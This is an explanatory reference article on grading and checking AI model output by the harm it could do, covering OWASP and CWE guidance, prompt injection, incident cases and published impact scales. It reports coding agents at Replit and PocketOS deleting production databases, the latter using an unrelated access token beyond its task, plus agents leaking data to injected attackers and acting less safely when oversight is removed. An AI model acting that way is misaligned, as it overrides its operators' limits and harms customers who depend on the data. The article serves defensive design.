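# Matching checks on AI model output to the harm the output could do

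## What happens when another system acts on a model's output

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, which has an effect only once something interprets it. For example, a person may read it and make a decision, a browser may turn it into a web page, or a database may run it as a query. A *downstream system* is any program, service or person that receives a model's output and may act on it. How much harm the output can do depends mostly on the downstream system.

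When the downstream system is a program, the usual connection is a *tool call*, a structured request in which the model names a function and gives its arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes this as a contract. The developer specifies which operations are available, and the model, which "never runs anything on its own", picks among them. As Anthropic documents it, the loop goes roughly like this:

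1. The developer's code sends the model the user's request along with a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, meaning a machine-readable description of the fields, types and allowed values its input must have.
2. If a tool would help, the model stops and outputs a tool call.
3. The developer's code (or, for some tools, Anthropic's servers) reads the name and arguments out of the call and runs the function.
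4. The code passes the result back to the model as new input, and the model writes its answer or makes another call.

The model's output changes nothing outside the program until step 3, so the code can still discard it before then. An *agent* is a model that works on a task through a series of tool calls, so it repeats this loop many times, often with nobody watching each pass.

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a kettle arrived broken. The shop's model could produce an *informational answer*, which is meant for a person to read and changes nothing by itself. Or it could produce an *action payload*, output that a program will execute, such as a tool call, a database query, a shell command or a payment request.

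| | Informational answer | Action payload |
|---|---|---|
| Output | "Order 1182 qualifies for a $40 refund. You can claim it on your account page." | `{"name": "issue_refund", "input": {"order_id": "1182", "amount": 40}}` |
| Downstream system | The customer | The shop's payment service |
| What happens next | The customer reads it and may file a claim | The service pays out $40 |
| If the right amount was $4 | Staff can still catch the error when the claim comes in | The shop has already overpaid by $36 |

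A single response can contain both text for a person to read and instructions for another system to act on. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the sample response starts with ordinary prose, followed by a tool call in a separate block with its own identifier, tool name and input. The wording of an output doesn't determine which kind it is. For example, a line of SQL (the standard database language) that deletes a table is harmless in a tutorial but destructive in a program that runs whatever SQL it receives.

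### Improper output handling

Security engineers have a name for passing output along without checking it. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, keeps a top ten for applications built on language models, and the fifth entry is OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* (2025). The entry covers insufficient validation, sanitization and handling of model output before it reaches other components. The reasoning is that a prompt can steer what a model writes, so an application that forwards the output unchecked gives whoever controls the prompt indirect access to everything behind it. The entry lists five routes to harm:

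- An application feeds the output to a system shell, the command line that controls a computer, or to a function that runs text as code. Whoever steers the output can then run commands on that machine.
- The model returns JavaScript or Markdown and the user's browser interprets it. An attacker's script then runs as if it were part of the site (cross-site scripting).
- An application executes SQL that the model wrote. In OWASP's example, a user asks a chat feature for a query that deletes every table, and unless something scrutinizes the query, the tables go.
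- An application builds a file path out of the output, and the path leads out of the intended folder to files that should be off limits.
- An application drops the output into an email template without neutralizing any code in it, and the recipients get a phishing message.

OWASP's main advice is to treat the model like any other user and validate what it sends to backend functions. The entry also recommends encoding output for its destination, so that a browser, for instance, displays a script as text instead of running it. These measures work well against hostile text but do much less to stop a valid request that shouldn't be carried out, a problem OWASP covers in a separate entry called Excessive Agency.

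The corresponding weakness class is *CWE-1426*, "Improper Validation of Generative AI Output", in MITRE's catalog of software flaws, the Common Weakness Enumeration. It covers products that use a generative AI component whose outputs can't be directly controlled, and that don't adequately check those outputs against the intended security, content or privacy policy. MITRE discourages analysts from filing real vulnerabilities under it and wants them to look for the root cause first, which is often an older weakness such as command injection or code injection that passes through a model. MITRE compares many of these cases to second-order SQL injection, in which an attacker stores hostile text in a database and a later query runs it.

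Some analysts use the label anyway. *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output*, the page for this class in the GCVE vulnerability database, lists three vulnerabilities, including a November 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code. We can infer very little from this low count about how common the weakness is, because MITRE discourages using the label.

### Why an honest user isn't enough

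Programmers have long distrusted what strangers type into web forms. A model's output needs the same treatment, though this is less obvious when the user is a well-meaning employee. According to MITRE's entry, the output "cannot be trusted", so the component that produces it should run without special privileges.

One reason is that the model can simply be wrong. A model that writes code may recommend a software package that doesn't exist, and OWASP warns that a developer who looks for it can end up downloading malware.

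Another is *prompt injection*, in which text planted in material the model reads makes it follow an outsider's instructions. In an example from The Record, a job applicant hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. The recruiter who uploads the CV has done nothing wrong. SiliconANGLE's *Four safeguards to stop your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reports that in July 2026 researchers tricked a GitHub agent into leaking data from private repositories.

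Prompt injection is hard to fix because language models don't separate commands from data. Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection, where an attacker types commands into a form field and a careless program pastes them into a query. Developers solved this by sending the command and the data separately. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'", so it may never be possible to stop prompt injection completely. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* therefore calls it a residual risk that designers have to plan around. If a system calls tools based on a model's output, its designers should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to those tools.

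The model can also overstep its task with no attacker involved. In July 2025, an agent made by the coding platform Replit deleted data from a customer's live production database. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced an automatic separation between development and production databases.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles reservations and payments for car rental businesses. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, the copy of a system where developers try out changes. It ran into a credential mismatch. Crane, the company's founder, wrote in a post on X the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, that the agent looked for an access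 token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to tell Railway, the company's hosting provider, to delete a storage volume. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the backups too.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to pick up cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

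Nothing about the request was malformed. It carried a working token and named a real volume. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which is Railway's own account, says the company's API treated it like any command from a developer's script. (An API is the interface through which programs send a service instructions.) Several checks could have stopped the deletion or made it easy to undo:

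- The agent's rules told it never to run destructive git commands unless the user asked. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, so on a literal reading the rule, as the agent quoted it, didn't even cover a call to a hosting provider. In any case it was only text in a prompt, and no program enforced it.
- Nobody had to approve the command. A legal commentary on Mondaq points out that the agent's configuration didn't require a person's approval for irreversible actions.
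- The token's permissions were far too broad. PocketOS had created it to manage web domains, but it worked for every operation in the account, so a job in staging could reach production.
- Railway's API ran the deletion immediately. The same action in Railway's dashboard came with 48 hours in which to undo it, but the older API route that the agent used had no such delay.
- The same command took away the backups too, at least from the customer's point of view.

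Crane and Railway disagree about token permissions and backups. Crane writes that Railway doesn't let users narrow a token's permissions. Abdelwahab lists token types limited to a single workspace or project, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Crane says the backups were stored in the deleted volume and were lost with it. Abdelwahab says they only looked unavailable, and that Railway also keeps separate offsite copies in case of disaster. The Mondaq commentary wrongly calls the request unauthenticated, because the command in Crane's post includes the token.

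Accounts of the recovery also conflict, mostly because they were written at different times. In the post, Crane wrote that PocketOS had fallen back on a three-month-old backup with significant gaps, and that after more than 30 hours Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the rest. On April 27 Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware, in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026), described the data as restored "apparently in full". A week later, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) still reported the old backup and the gaps, alongside a statement from Railway that it had restored everything. Crane's update and Railway's account agree and are the most direct evidence, so the data very probably came back, though only Railway's statement supports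 the claim that every record did.

Press coverage emphasized the agent's "confession", a message listing the rules it had broken. The message is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, because it is more model output, written afterwards when Crane asked for an explanation. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* makes the same point and recommends relying on session logs. Crane went through the logs and the rules file on camera for that piece. ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents, so it has an interest in blaming missing controls, but the evidence about the token and the API seems to support that explanation.

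The developer Alexey Grigorev seems to have drawn a similar lesson from an accident in March 2026. Chandler recounts how a Claude Code agent deleted the production database of Grigorev's course platform, DataTalks.Club, while trying to clean up duplicates it had created by mistake. The hosting provider restored the data within a day. Grigorev then added backups, daily restore tests and deletion protection, but did not change the agent.

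### When an answer does the damage

A small claims case against Air Canada suggests that answers to customers need checking too, not only action payloads. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page on the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but didn't get the refund.

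In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer. The tribunal reasoned that customers shouldn't have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

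Business Law Today notes that the decision isn't a court ruling. The tribunal compensated Moffatt for relying on a false statement, rather than enforcing the chatbot's promise as a contract. Air Canada gave no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. Still, the chatbot's answer cost the company money because a person acted on it, even though the chatbot executed nothing itself. The sum was small, but the chatbot could have given the same answer to every bereaved passenger who asked. The AI Incident Database lists a comparable case in which a support bot for Cursor reportedly invented a login policy and customers cancelled their subscriptions.

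### Why not check everything

A format check would have caught neither the deletion nor the bad advice, because the request to Railway was valid and the chatbot's reply was in good English. Comparing the reply with the airline's fare rules would have exposed the error, and a rule enforced outside the model could have held the deletion until a person approved it.

Developers can choose from several kinds of check. They can require an output to have the right fields and types, then test whether its content is correct. They can apply a policy on which actions to allow, refuse or send for approval. They can remove passwords and other sensitive text, as well as scripts and other active content. They can also have a second model or a person review an action before it runs.

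Applying all of these checks to every output would be slow and expensive. Having a second model review an output means paying for another model call and waiting for it. A 48-hour hold is sensible before deleting a database but would make a chatbot useless. Human attention is probably the scarcest resource, because someone who has to approve every trivial step is liable to stop reading the requests, including any important ones. ServiceNow reports that in the PocketOS case, the agent worked much faster than Crane could review. Abdelwahab's rule of thumb is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". To follow it, a developer first has to grade each output by its *impact level*, the worst effect it could have.

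## Grading an output by the harm it could do

A program can grade a tool call before the developer's code runs it. The grade is based on how bad the result could be if the code carries out the call exactly as written. How likely the model is to be wrong and whether the agent has permission are separate questions. The PocketOS agent had a valid token, but that didn't make the deleted data any easier to recover.

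Most tool calls by AI agents are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes a sample of 998,481 calls that customers' agents made through the company's API in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude classified the calls, and about 8,000 of them (0.8%) appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from tests, so the share could be very different for an agent that handles payments. Even so, a grader that picks out the dangerous calls would let developers keep their slowest checks for a small minority.

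### Five properties to look at

Reversibility is the most obvious property, and it requires more than the word suggests. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three conditions for fully restoring an earlier state. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the person or account that acted must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change in the meantime. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two. A refund for a wrong charge compensates the customer but doesn't fully restore the earlier state, because the customer went without the money for a while.

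The same action can be reversible in one system and permanent in another. Owiredu-Ashley (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, counts adding text to a file as irreversible in a test environment whose cloud drive keeps no old versions, but notes that it would be reversible on a drive with version history. So developers have to determine which actions are reversible in each environment. Kang and colleagues' *POLAR* (2026) uses a hand-written map of which operations reverse which, and its gate blocks any call that has no acceptable way to undo it. Four of the six airline agents in the tests scored better on average with the gate, but someone has to extend the map for every new set of tools.

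Another property is whether an action affects people other than the user. Deleting your own draft affects only you, while cancelling a meeting affects everyone invited. An action can also affect people who receive no message about it but depend on the thing it changes. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a personal draft with an email template that a whole company uses. It also considers how vulnerable the affected party is, and counts an action as riskier if it involves a child or a health record.

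An action can also grant privilege, the power to do more later. Sharing a folder or creating an access token may do no damage at the time, but the grader may never see what the new holder does with that access. Owiredu-Ashley's grading rules therefore test for privilege first. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, call changes to permissions and infrastructure "irreversible and risk-amplifying".

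Size matters too. A $40,000 refund can do more harm than a $40 refund, even though both are the same operation and equally reversible. Shang and colleagues split size into the harmfulness of the action itself, such as the amount it transfers, and the number of people or things it directly affects.

Finally, an action can expose data. Reading a customer's record doesn't change the database, but if the record leaks, restoring a backup won't undo the leak. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) rates tools on five levels and puts access to sensitive data on the same level as a lasting write.

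### Why the tool's name isn't enough

Two calls to the same tool can need different grades. Younesi (2026, *Do I Need the Cloud?*) assigns risk to the call, meaning the tool together with its arguments. A tool that deletes emails in bulk might remove one newsletter's emails or empty the whole mailbox, depending on the filter.

The potential harm can depend just as much on where the output is sent. On Owiredu-Ashley's scale, creating a calendar event is a minor, reversible action if the user is the only participant, and a more serious one if the invitation goes to an attacker's address. Sometimes the grader needs more information than the call's arguments provide. A call to cancel an event may contain only the event's identifier, so the grader has to look up who was going to attend.

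The name of a general-purpose tool gives almost no indication of what a particular call will do. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which sorted 177,000 tools by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act, points out that a tool for acting freely in an open environment greatly expands what an agent can do. The effect of a call to a system shell, for instance, depends almost entirely on the argument.

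Waghmare and Sufi deal with this by starting from the broadest effect a tool could have. Their classifier lowers the grade only when the arguments match a narrow form that someone has explicitly described as safer. The absence of an alarming keyword isn't enough to lower it. Even a database query that starts with SELECT, SQL's command for reading, may call functions that do more than read. A tool that the classifier doesn't recognize gets the highest grade.

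Some researchers grade tools without looking at the arguments passed to them. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026), for example, gives each tool a low, medium or high risk level. This makes sense when a developer is choosing which tools to show an agent, because there are no arguments to inspect yet, but it is too crude for deciding whether a particular call should run.

### A working scale from 0 to 3

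The impact levels below are this reference's own simplification, not a published standard. The examples come from the online shop with the broken kettle.

| Level | Worst effect if used as intended | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Text a person may ignore | A summary of the order for a staff member |
| 1 | A change the user can fully undo | A private note on the order |
| 2 | An effect on others, or one that costs something to reverse | A $40 refund, or an email to the customer |
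| 3 | An effect that nobody can undo, or that grants access | Deleting the only copy of the order history, or creating an administrator account |

An action's level is that of its worst property. A lookup stays at level 0 as long as the result goes only to someone entitled to see it. Sending the same record to a stranger is level 3, because nobody can take it back. Size has no level of its own, so a developer should set a threshold above which an action moves to a higher level. A $40,000 refund probably belongs at level 3.

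Informational answers aren't automatically level 0 either. Customers were supposed to rely on what Air Canada's chatbot told them, and its wrong answer cost money to put right, so it fits level 2.

### How the published scales compare

Younesi's four tiers come closest to grading an output by the harm it could do. R0 covers reading, R1 covers reversible changes with little impact, R2 covers changes that outsiders can see or that involve money or privacy, and R3 covers actions that are destructive or hard to reverse. Younesi describes the tiers as research annotations, not a security standard.

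Waghmare and Sufi's Reversibility Classes also use the letter R, but there are five of them:

- R0, no effect: the call changes nothing outside.
- R1, restorable: the account that acted can put back a recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change.
- R2, compensable: a further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost.
- R3, hard to recover: recovery takes another person, an outside process or open-ended effort. Changes to access and credentials belong here.
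- R4, irreversible: the call discloses something, destroys it for good or has some other effect that nobody can recall or make up for.

Owiredu-Ashley grades the worst thing an agent did on an attacker's behalf, from L0 to L6. L0 means no harm, and L1 means an attempt that a control blocked. Completed actions that affect only the user are L2 if they are reversible and L3 if they aren't. L4 covers effects on another person, an outside address or shared data, and L5 covers actions that expand privilege. L6 is a chain of increasingly harmful actions.

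In a September 2026 working draft, Hsu and colleagues sort actions in finance into twelve classes, ordered mostly by reversibility. The first four are reading (A1), analysis (A2), drafting for a person (A3) and recommending (A4). Next come internal notes (A5), internal commitments such as closing a case (A6), messages to outsiders (A7) and limited transactions such as blocking a card (A8). The highest classes are moving funds (A9), filing reports with regulators (A10), changing access or infrastructure (A11) and delegating to other agents (A12). The draft also attaches six modifiers to each deployed agent, including how sensitive its data is and how many people it affects, since an agent that reads confidential files would rank as harmless by class alone.

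The table below grades five actions on each scale. Where a paper doesn't rate the exact action, the grade follows from the paper's definitions. The grades in Owiredu-Ashley's column apply to actions that serve an attacker, since an email the user asked for would count as L0.

| Action | Working scale | Younesi | Waghmare and Sufi | Owiredu-Ashley | Hsu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search a calendar | 0 | R0 | R0 | L0 | A1 |
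| Save an email draft | 1 | R1 | R1 | L2 | A3 |
| Email an outsider | 2, or 3 if confidential | R2 | R4 | L4 | A7 |
| Permanently delete a private file | 3 | R3 | R4 | L3 | No clear match |
| Let an outsider view a file | 3 | R2 | R4 | L5 | A11 |

The scales agree about harmless actions but disagree about the outside email. Waghmare and Sufi put it in their top class because the recipient can't unread it. Owiredu-Ashley ranks it above permanent deletion because it reaches someone else, while Younesi ranks it below permanent deletion. Each scale prioritizes a different property, so a developer who borrows one should check that it puts the right harm at the top. The working scale keeps routine emails at level 2 because otherwise an order confirmation would get the same grade as wiping a database.

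### Labels that come with the tool

Grading thousands of tools by hand takes a lot of work, but many tools come with risk labels. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools, has let tool makers add four yes-or-no hints since March 2025. According to the project's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), the hints cover whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes can be destructive, whether it is safe to repeat a call with the same arguments, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. If a hint is missing, the client program that connects to the tool is supposed to assume the worst. But many servers provide no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults.

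The main weakness is that the tool's maker writes the hints. A malicious server can describe a tool as read-only and then delete files with it, so the specification tells clients not to trust hints from servers they don't already trust. The blog recommends using the hints to decide when to show a confirmation prompt, but says guarantees should come from controls such as sandboxing, which confines a program to a sealed-off area.

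The hints also stay the same whatever the arguments are. The project's interest group on annotations lists labels that change from call to call as an open question (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The July 2026 revision of the standard doesn't seem to have settled it, since *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists no change to the hints.

Waghmare and Sufi measured how far the hints differ from a more detailed grading. They built a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers, with AI help, and gave each tool a class. About 62% of the tools are R0 and 21% are R4. The R4 share is far above the 0.8% of calls that looked irreversible in Anthropic's sample. The definitions differ, and agents presumably also use their harmless tools much more often.

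The researchers could compare the registry's class with the maker's hints for 481 of the tools. When they translated the hints into classes, the result differed from the registry's class for 118 tools, or about a quarter. The class based on the hints was higher for 85 of these tools and lower for 33. Some of these differences were inevitable because no combination of hints translates to R2, the class for actions that someone can compensate for.

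If a developer required approval from R2 upwards, whether 61 of the tools needed approval would depend on whether the developer used the hints or the registry. Using the hints would require approval for 41 tools that would not need it under the registry, which is mostly a nuisance. It would also allow 20 tools to run without the approval they would need under the registry, including ten that are labelled irreversible in the registry and read-only in the hints. The registry is only a draft, so some of the errors may be in the registry itself. The classifier passed all 738 checks of its argument rules, but the expected answers came from those rules, so the result shows only that the code follows them.

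### When undo destroys someone else's work

Level 1 depends on a promise that the user can fully undo the change. Waghmare and Sufi tested several such promises in small, artificial setups.

In one experiment they edited a text file as an agent might, sometimes followed that with a later edit by someone else, and then tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

- Restoring a saved copy of the whole file brought back the original text. It also erased the later edit in all eight cases that had one.
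- Restoring the copy only if nobody had touched the file since protected the later edit every time, but it left the agent's mistake in place.
- A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit when the later one was in a separate paragraph. When both edits were on the same line it stopped and changed nothing.

Git had a similar problem. Its documented undo worked after an ordinary commit (a saved set of changes), but if a colleague had committed since, the same kind of undo removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's. Undoing a commit that completed a merge also lost Git's record that the merge had been pending.

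The researchers created a table in a database, let someone else add a row, and then dropped the table. The row disappeared, and the database looked exactly as it had at the start. This would have counted as a perfect recovery in a test that only compares the state before and after.

Even closing a browser tab could not always be fully undone. Reopening the tab restored unsaved text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text in a rich-text editor. The browsers ran under different conditions, so the browser itself may not explain why Safari differed.

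The researchers chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results don't measure how often undo fails in practice. They do show that an undo command isn't enough to justify level 1, and that a change can stop being level 1 once someone else builds on it. A developer can save the earlier state before the call and check for later edits before restoring it. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, the lower class applies only if the system confirms the saved copy first. Otherwise, the call goes back to its original class.

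### What a pass-or-fail score misses

Grades also help judge whether a defense works. Tests of prompt injection usually report an attack-success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker got what they wanted. Saving an attacker's note to a private file and sharing a confidential document with the attacker each count as one success.

Owiredu-Ashley's July 2026 study used a rule-based program to grade 410 episodes from AgentDojo, a test environment that plants hostile instructions in the emails and files an agent reads. The program checked whether the arguments of each completed action, such as an email address, matched the attacker's goal.

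One defense removed dangerous tools from the set available to the agent. With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the attack-success rate fell from 40% to 0%. But in one of the 55 defended episodes, the agent no longer had a tool for sending email, so it invited the attacker's address to a calendar event titled "Important message!". AgentDojo checked for an email and recorded a successful defense, although the severity grader rated the episode L4.

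A second defense, which marks untrusted text with delimiters, lowered the attack-success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of L5 and L6 episodes rose from one to three. With 50 episodes in each group, a difference of two could easily be chance, though Owiredu-Ashley interprets it as the surviving attacks becoming more dangerous. The calendar invitation is better evidence, because a single case is enough to show that a leak can occur even when the score is 0%. The other three models in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, took no harmful actions, so all of the harm came from one old and inexpensive model.

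The study also tested whether language models could do the grading. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each read plain descriptions of 188 episodes and assigned a level to every episode. Their agreement was 0.91 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Each model gave the same level as the rule-based program in at least 86% of cases.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the judges mostly had to tell harmless episodes (L0) from messages to outsiders (L4). Of the 188 episodes, 94 were L0, 79 were L4, and none were L1 or L2, so the result is little evidence of how well the judges make finer distinctions. All three judges also failed on L6, rating every escalating chain as L4. They apparently noticed the worst single action but missed that a later step had made things worse. There were only three such chains, which is too few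 to measure an error rate, but the failure is a reason for caution.

### Should oversight lower the grade?

*AURA-Eval* tests whether the agents themselves respond to changes in risk. Shang and colleagues took 157 recorded agent tasks, cut each off just before a risky decision, and rewrote the situation along one of six dimensions. Five fit the properties above: harm intensity, scale, the vulnerability of the target, how much else depends on it, and reversibility. The sixth is oversight, meaning whether anyone can step in before the action takes effect. Granting privilege has no dimension of its own.

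The researchers ran 20 models on 1,249 items, and a panel of three models judged whether each next action was safe. Removing oversight made the most difference. Among cases where an agent had acted safely in the original version, 45 of 86 became unsafe when the rewrite removed oversight, compared with 14 of 78 when it increased the scale. In one example, models that had held back from sending customers' personal data outside the company sent it once the user had approved sharing in advance and was no longer available, even though the data was just as sensitive.

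Even the frontier models acted unsafely in 27% to 40% of cases when there was no safe way to do what the user asked, compared with 5% to 7% when there was one. This is a good reason not to let an agent grade its own actions.

It is better to grade an action's impact as if there were no oversight, because the impact level is supposed to determine how much oversight the action gets. A deletion that someone will review is less worrying than one that runs by itself. But if the review lowered the deletion to level 1, and level 1 actions didn't need a review, the system would drop the check that had made the deletion safe.

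### Harmless steps that add up

A grader that checks one call at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. Suppose the shop's agent pays a hundred $40 refunds to the same account. Each is an ordinary level 2 action, but together they cost the shop $4,000. To catch this, the grader has to keep a running total of refunds.

Data theft often works by combining steps. The MCP blog cites what the developer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, look up private emails and send them to the attacker. The email search looks innocent on its own. The blog therefore treats risk as a property of the whole session, especially since people often combine tools from several servers. Hsu and colleagues describe a version in which three agents together carry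 out an action that none could perform alone. One retrieves data, another prepares a transaction and a third submits it.

Waghmare and Sufi's software includes a *session guard* for this problem. Once the agent has read data, the guard raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. To test it, the researchers counted where the guard would have requested approval in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from AgentDojo and a benchmark of customer service tasks. The attacker succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of those successes to a specific action.

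| Rule for asking approval | Attack actions caught, of 29 | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Only for high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| By whether the call reads or writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Treating web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

Catching 11 more attacks took only nine more requests, but all 11 depend on treating a web visit as a way for data to escape. That is reasonable, because an agent can put private data into the web address it visits. The 29 out of 29 result isn't a general detection rate, because it leaves out 18 successful attacks that the researchers couldn't link to one action, and nobody knows whether a person would have refused the requests.

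The guard also did not make approval requests less frequent. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent had completed its task, only 119 would have finished without one.

### When graders disagree

People and models often grade the same action differently. To check their registry, Waghmare and Sufi drew 150 tools from it, and Sufi reviewed them. An AI system proposed most of the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches, leaving two tools unrated for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry's, 67 were higher and six were lower.

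Nearly all the stable ratings were at the ends of the scale. The review confirmed 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but only one of 31 in R1. The sample deliberately included every R1 and R2 tool, so it makes the registry look less stable than it is. Weighting by the registry's actual mix gives a match of about 74%. But the boundary between R1 and R2 is where the software starts prompting for approval by default, and the review moved the other 30 R1 tools across it. One of the authors did the review with AI suggestions in view, so it can't show which set of ratings is right.

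Many of the differences came from unstated assumptions, such as who can carry out the recovery or whether an outsider might notice the change. For example, when an agent moves a meeting, everyone invited gets a notification. Waghmare and Sufi's rules grade only the calendar change, while Younesi counts the notification and grades the call R2. Writing down which effects count would probably settle more of these disputes than adding graders.

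More graders can still help, because a split among them signals that a grade may be wrong. In *AURA-Eval*, three people labeled each of 84 actions safe or unsafe, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76. A panel of five model judges matched the human label in 66 cases, or 79%. When all five judges agreed, they matched it 97% of the time. The judges assessed safety, not impact level, but the same approach should work for impact level, with unanimous grades accepted and splits resolved by using the highest grade or asking a person.

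## Setting how strict each check should be

After grading a tool call, a program still needs a limit on how likely a mistake can be before it stops the call. A 1% chance of a mistake is probably fine for writing a private note but far too high for deleting the only copy of a database. Comparing the average harm from allowing the call with the average harm from stopping it gives a simple rule for setting the limit. The inputs to this rule are hard to measure, which is a good reason to use a few fixed thresholds instead.

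### When to block

Checks make two kinds of error. A *miss* is a harmful output that a check lets through, and a *false block* is a harmless output that a check stops. False blocks are a problem too, because a customer has to wait or an employee has to redo the work by hand.

Let *p* be the chance that an output is harmful, *H* the loss if it goes through, and *c* the cost of a false block. Allowing the output costs *pH* on average. Blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*c* on average, since a block only costs anything if the output was harmless. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*c* is less than *pH*, which rearranges to:

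*p* > *c* / (*c* + *H*)

Suppose a false block costs the online shop $2 in staff time. If a harmful output would cost $20, the threshold is 2/22, so the shop should block an output only if its chance of being harmful is above about 9%. If a harmful output would cost $20,000, the threshold drops to 2/20,002, or about 0.01%, so the shop should block an output with even a 1 in 5,000 chance of being harmful.

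The threshold depends only on the ratio of *H* to *c*. If the shop's website is down and an agent proposes an urgent database repair, a false block might cost $2,000 in lost sales. With *H* at $20,000, the threshold is again 9%, the same as for the $20 mistake. So a severe action doesn't always need a strict check, although in practice a false block usually costs much less than the harm the check guards against.

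### When to pay for a review

The shop can also have someone review the output first. Suppose a review costs *r*, and the reviewer catches a share *d* of harmful outputs and never stops a harmless one. The average cost is then *r* + *p*(1 − *d*)*H*, which is the cost of the review plus the average harm from outputs the reviewer misses.

Review costs less than allowing the output when *p* is above *r*/(*dH*), and less than blocking it when *p* is below (*c* − *r*)/(*c* + (1 − *d*)*H*). The table shows the range of *p* in which review is the cheapest of the three choices when a false block costs $2 and a review costs 50 cents.

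| Share of harmful outputs the reviewer catches | Review is cheapest if *H* = $20 and *p* is | Review is cheapest if *H* = $20,000 and *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.8% to 37.5% | 0.0028% to 0.075% |
| 50% | 5% to 12.5% | 0.005% to 0.015% |
| 30% | 8.3% to 9.4% | 0.0083% to 0.0107% |
| 20% | Never | Never |

A weak reviewer is worth using over a narrower range of harm probabilities. The reviewer catches too little to justify the review when harm is unlikely, and lets so much through when harm is likely that the shop would do better to block everything.

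The range disappears once *d* falls to *r*(*c* + *H*)/(*cH*), which is very close to *r*/*c* when *H* is much larger than *c*. In the example, *r* is a quarter of *c*, so the reviewer has to catch at least about a quarter of harmful outputs. If the reviewer catches fewer, a larger *H* doesn't make review worthwhile, because it also makes blocking more attractive.

Real reviewers also stop some harmless outputs. If they stop a share *f* of harmless outputs, review is better than allowing the output only when *p* is above (*r* + *fc*)/(*dH* + *fc*). For a reviewer who catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones, the lower end of the range at *H* = $20 moves from 2.8% to 3.3%. This change is small, but it grows with the cost of a false block.

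### Problems with the formula

The rule is correct if its numbers are accurate, so it needs a calibrated *p*, meaning that about 1% of all the outputs scored at 1% really are harmful. Language models and classifiers produce scores that look like probabilities but often aren't calibrated. In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, a proposed architecture for systems of agents, Sharma and Shah (2026) don't treat a model's own probability as confidence that an action is safe. They would combine it with other evidence, such as data quality and validation results, to decide whether to proceed, retry, ask a person or stop. But they leave the method for combining the evidence to a later specification, so a developer can't yet get *p* this way.

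Errors in *p* cost the most when the possible loss is large. Suppose a classifier puts the chance of harm at 0.005% when it is really 0.05%. If the loss would be $20, the mistake doesn't change the decision, because both numbers are far below the 9% threshold. If the loss would be $20,000, the shop allows an output it should have blocked, at an average cost of $10 instead of $2.

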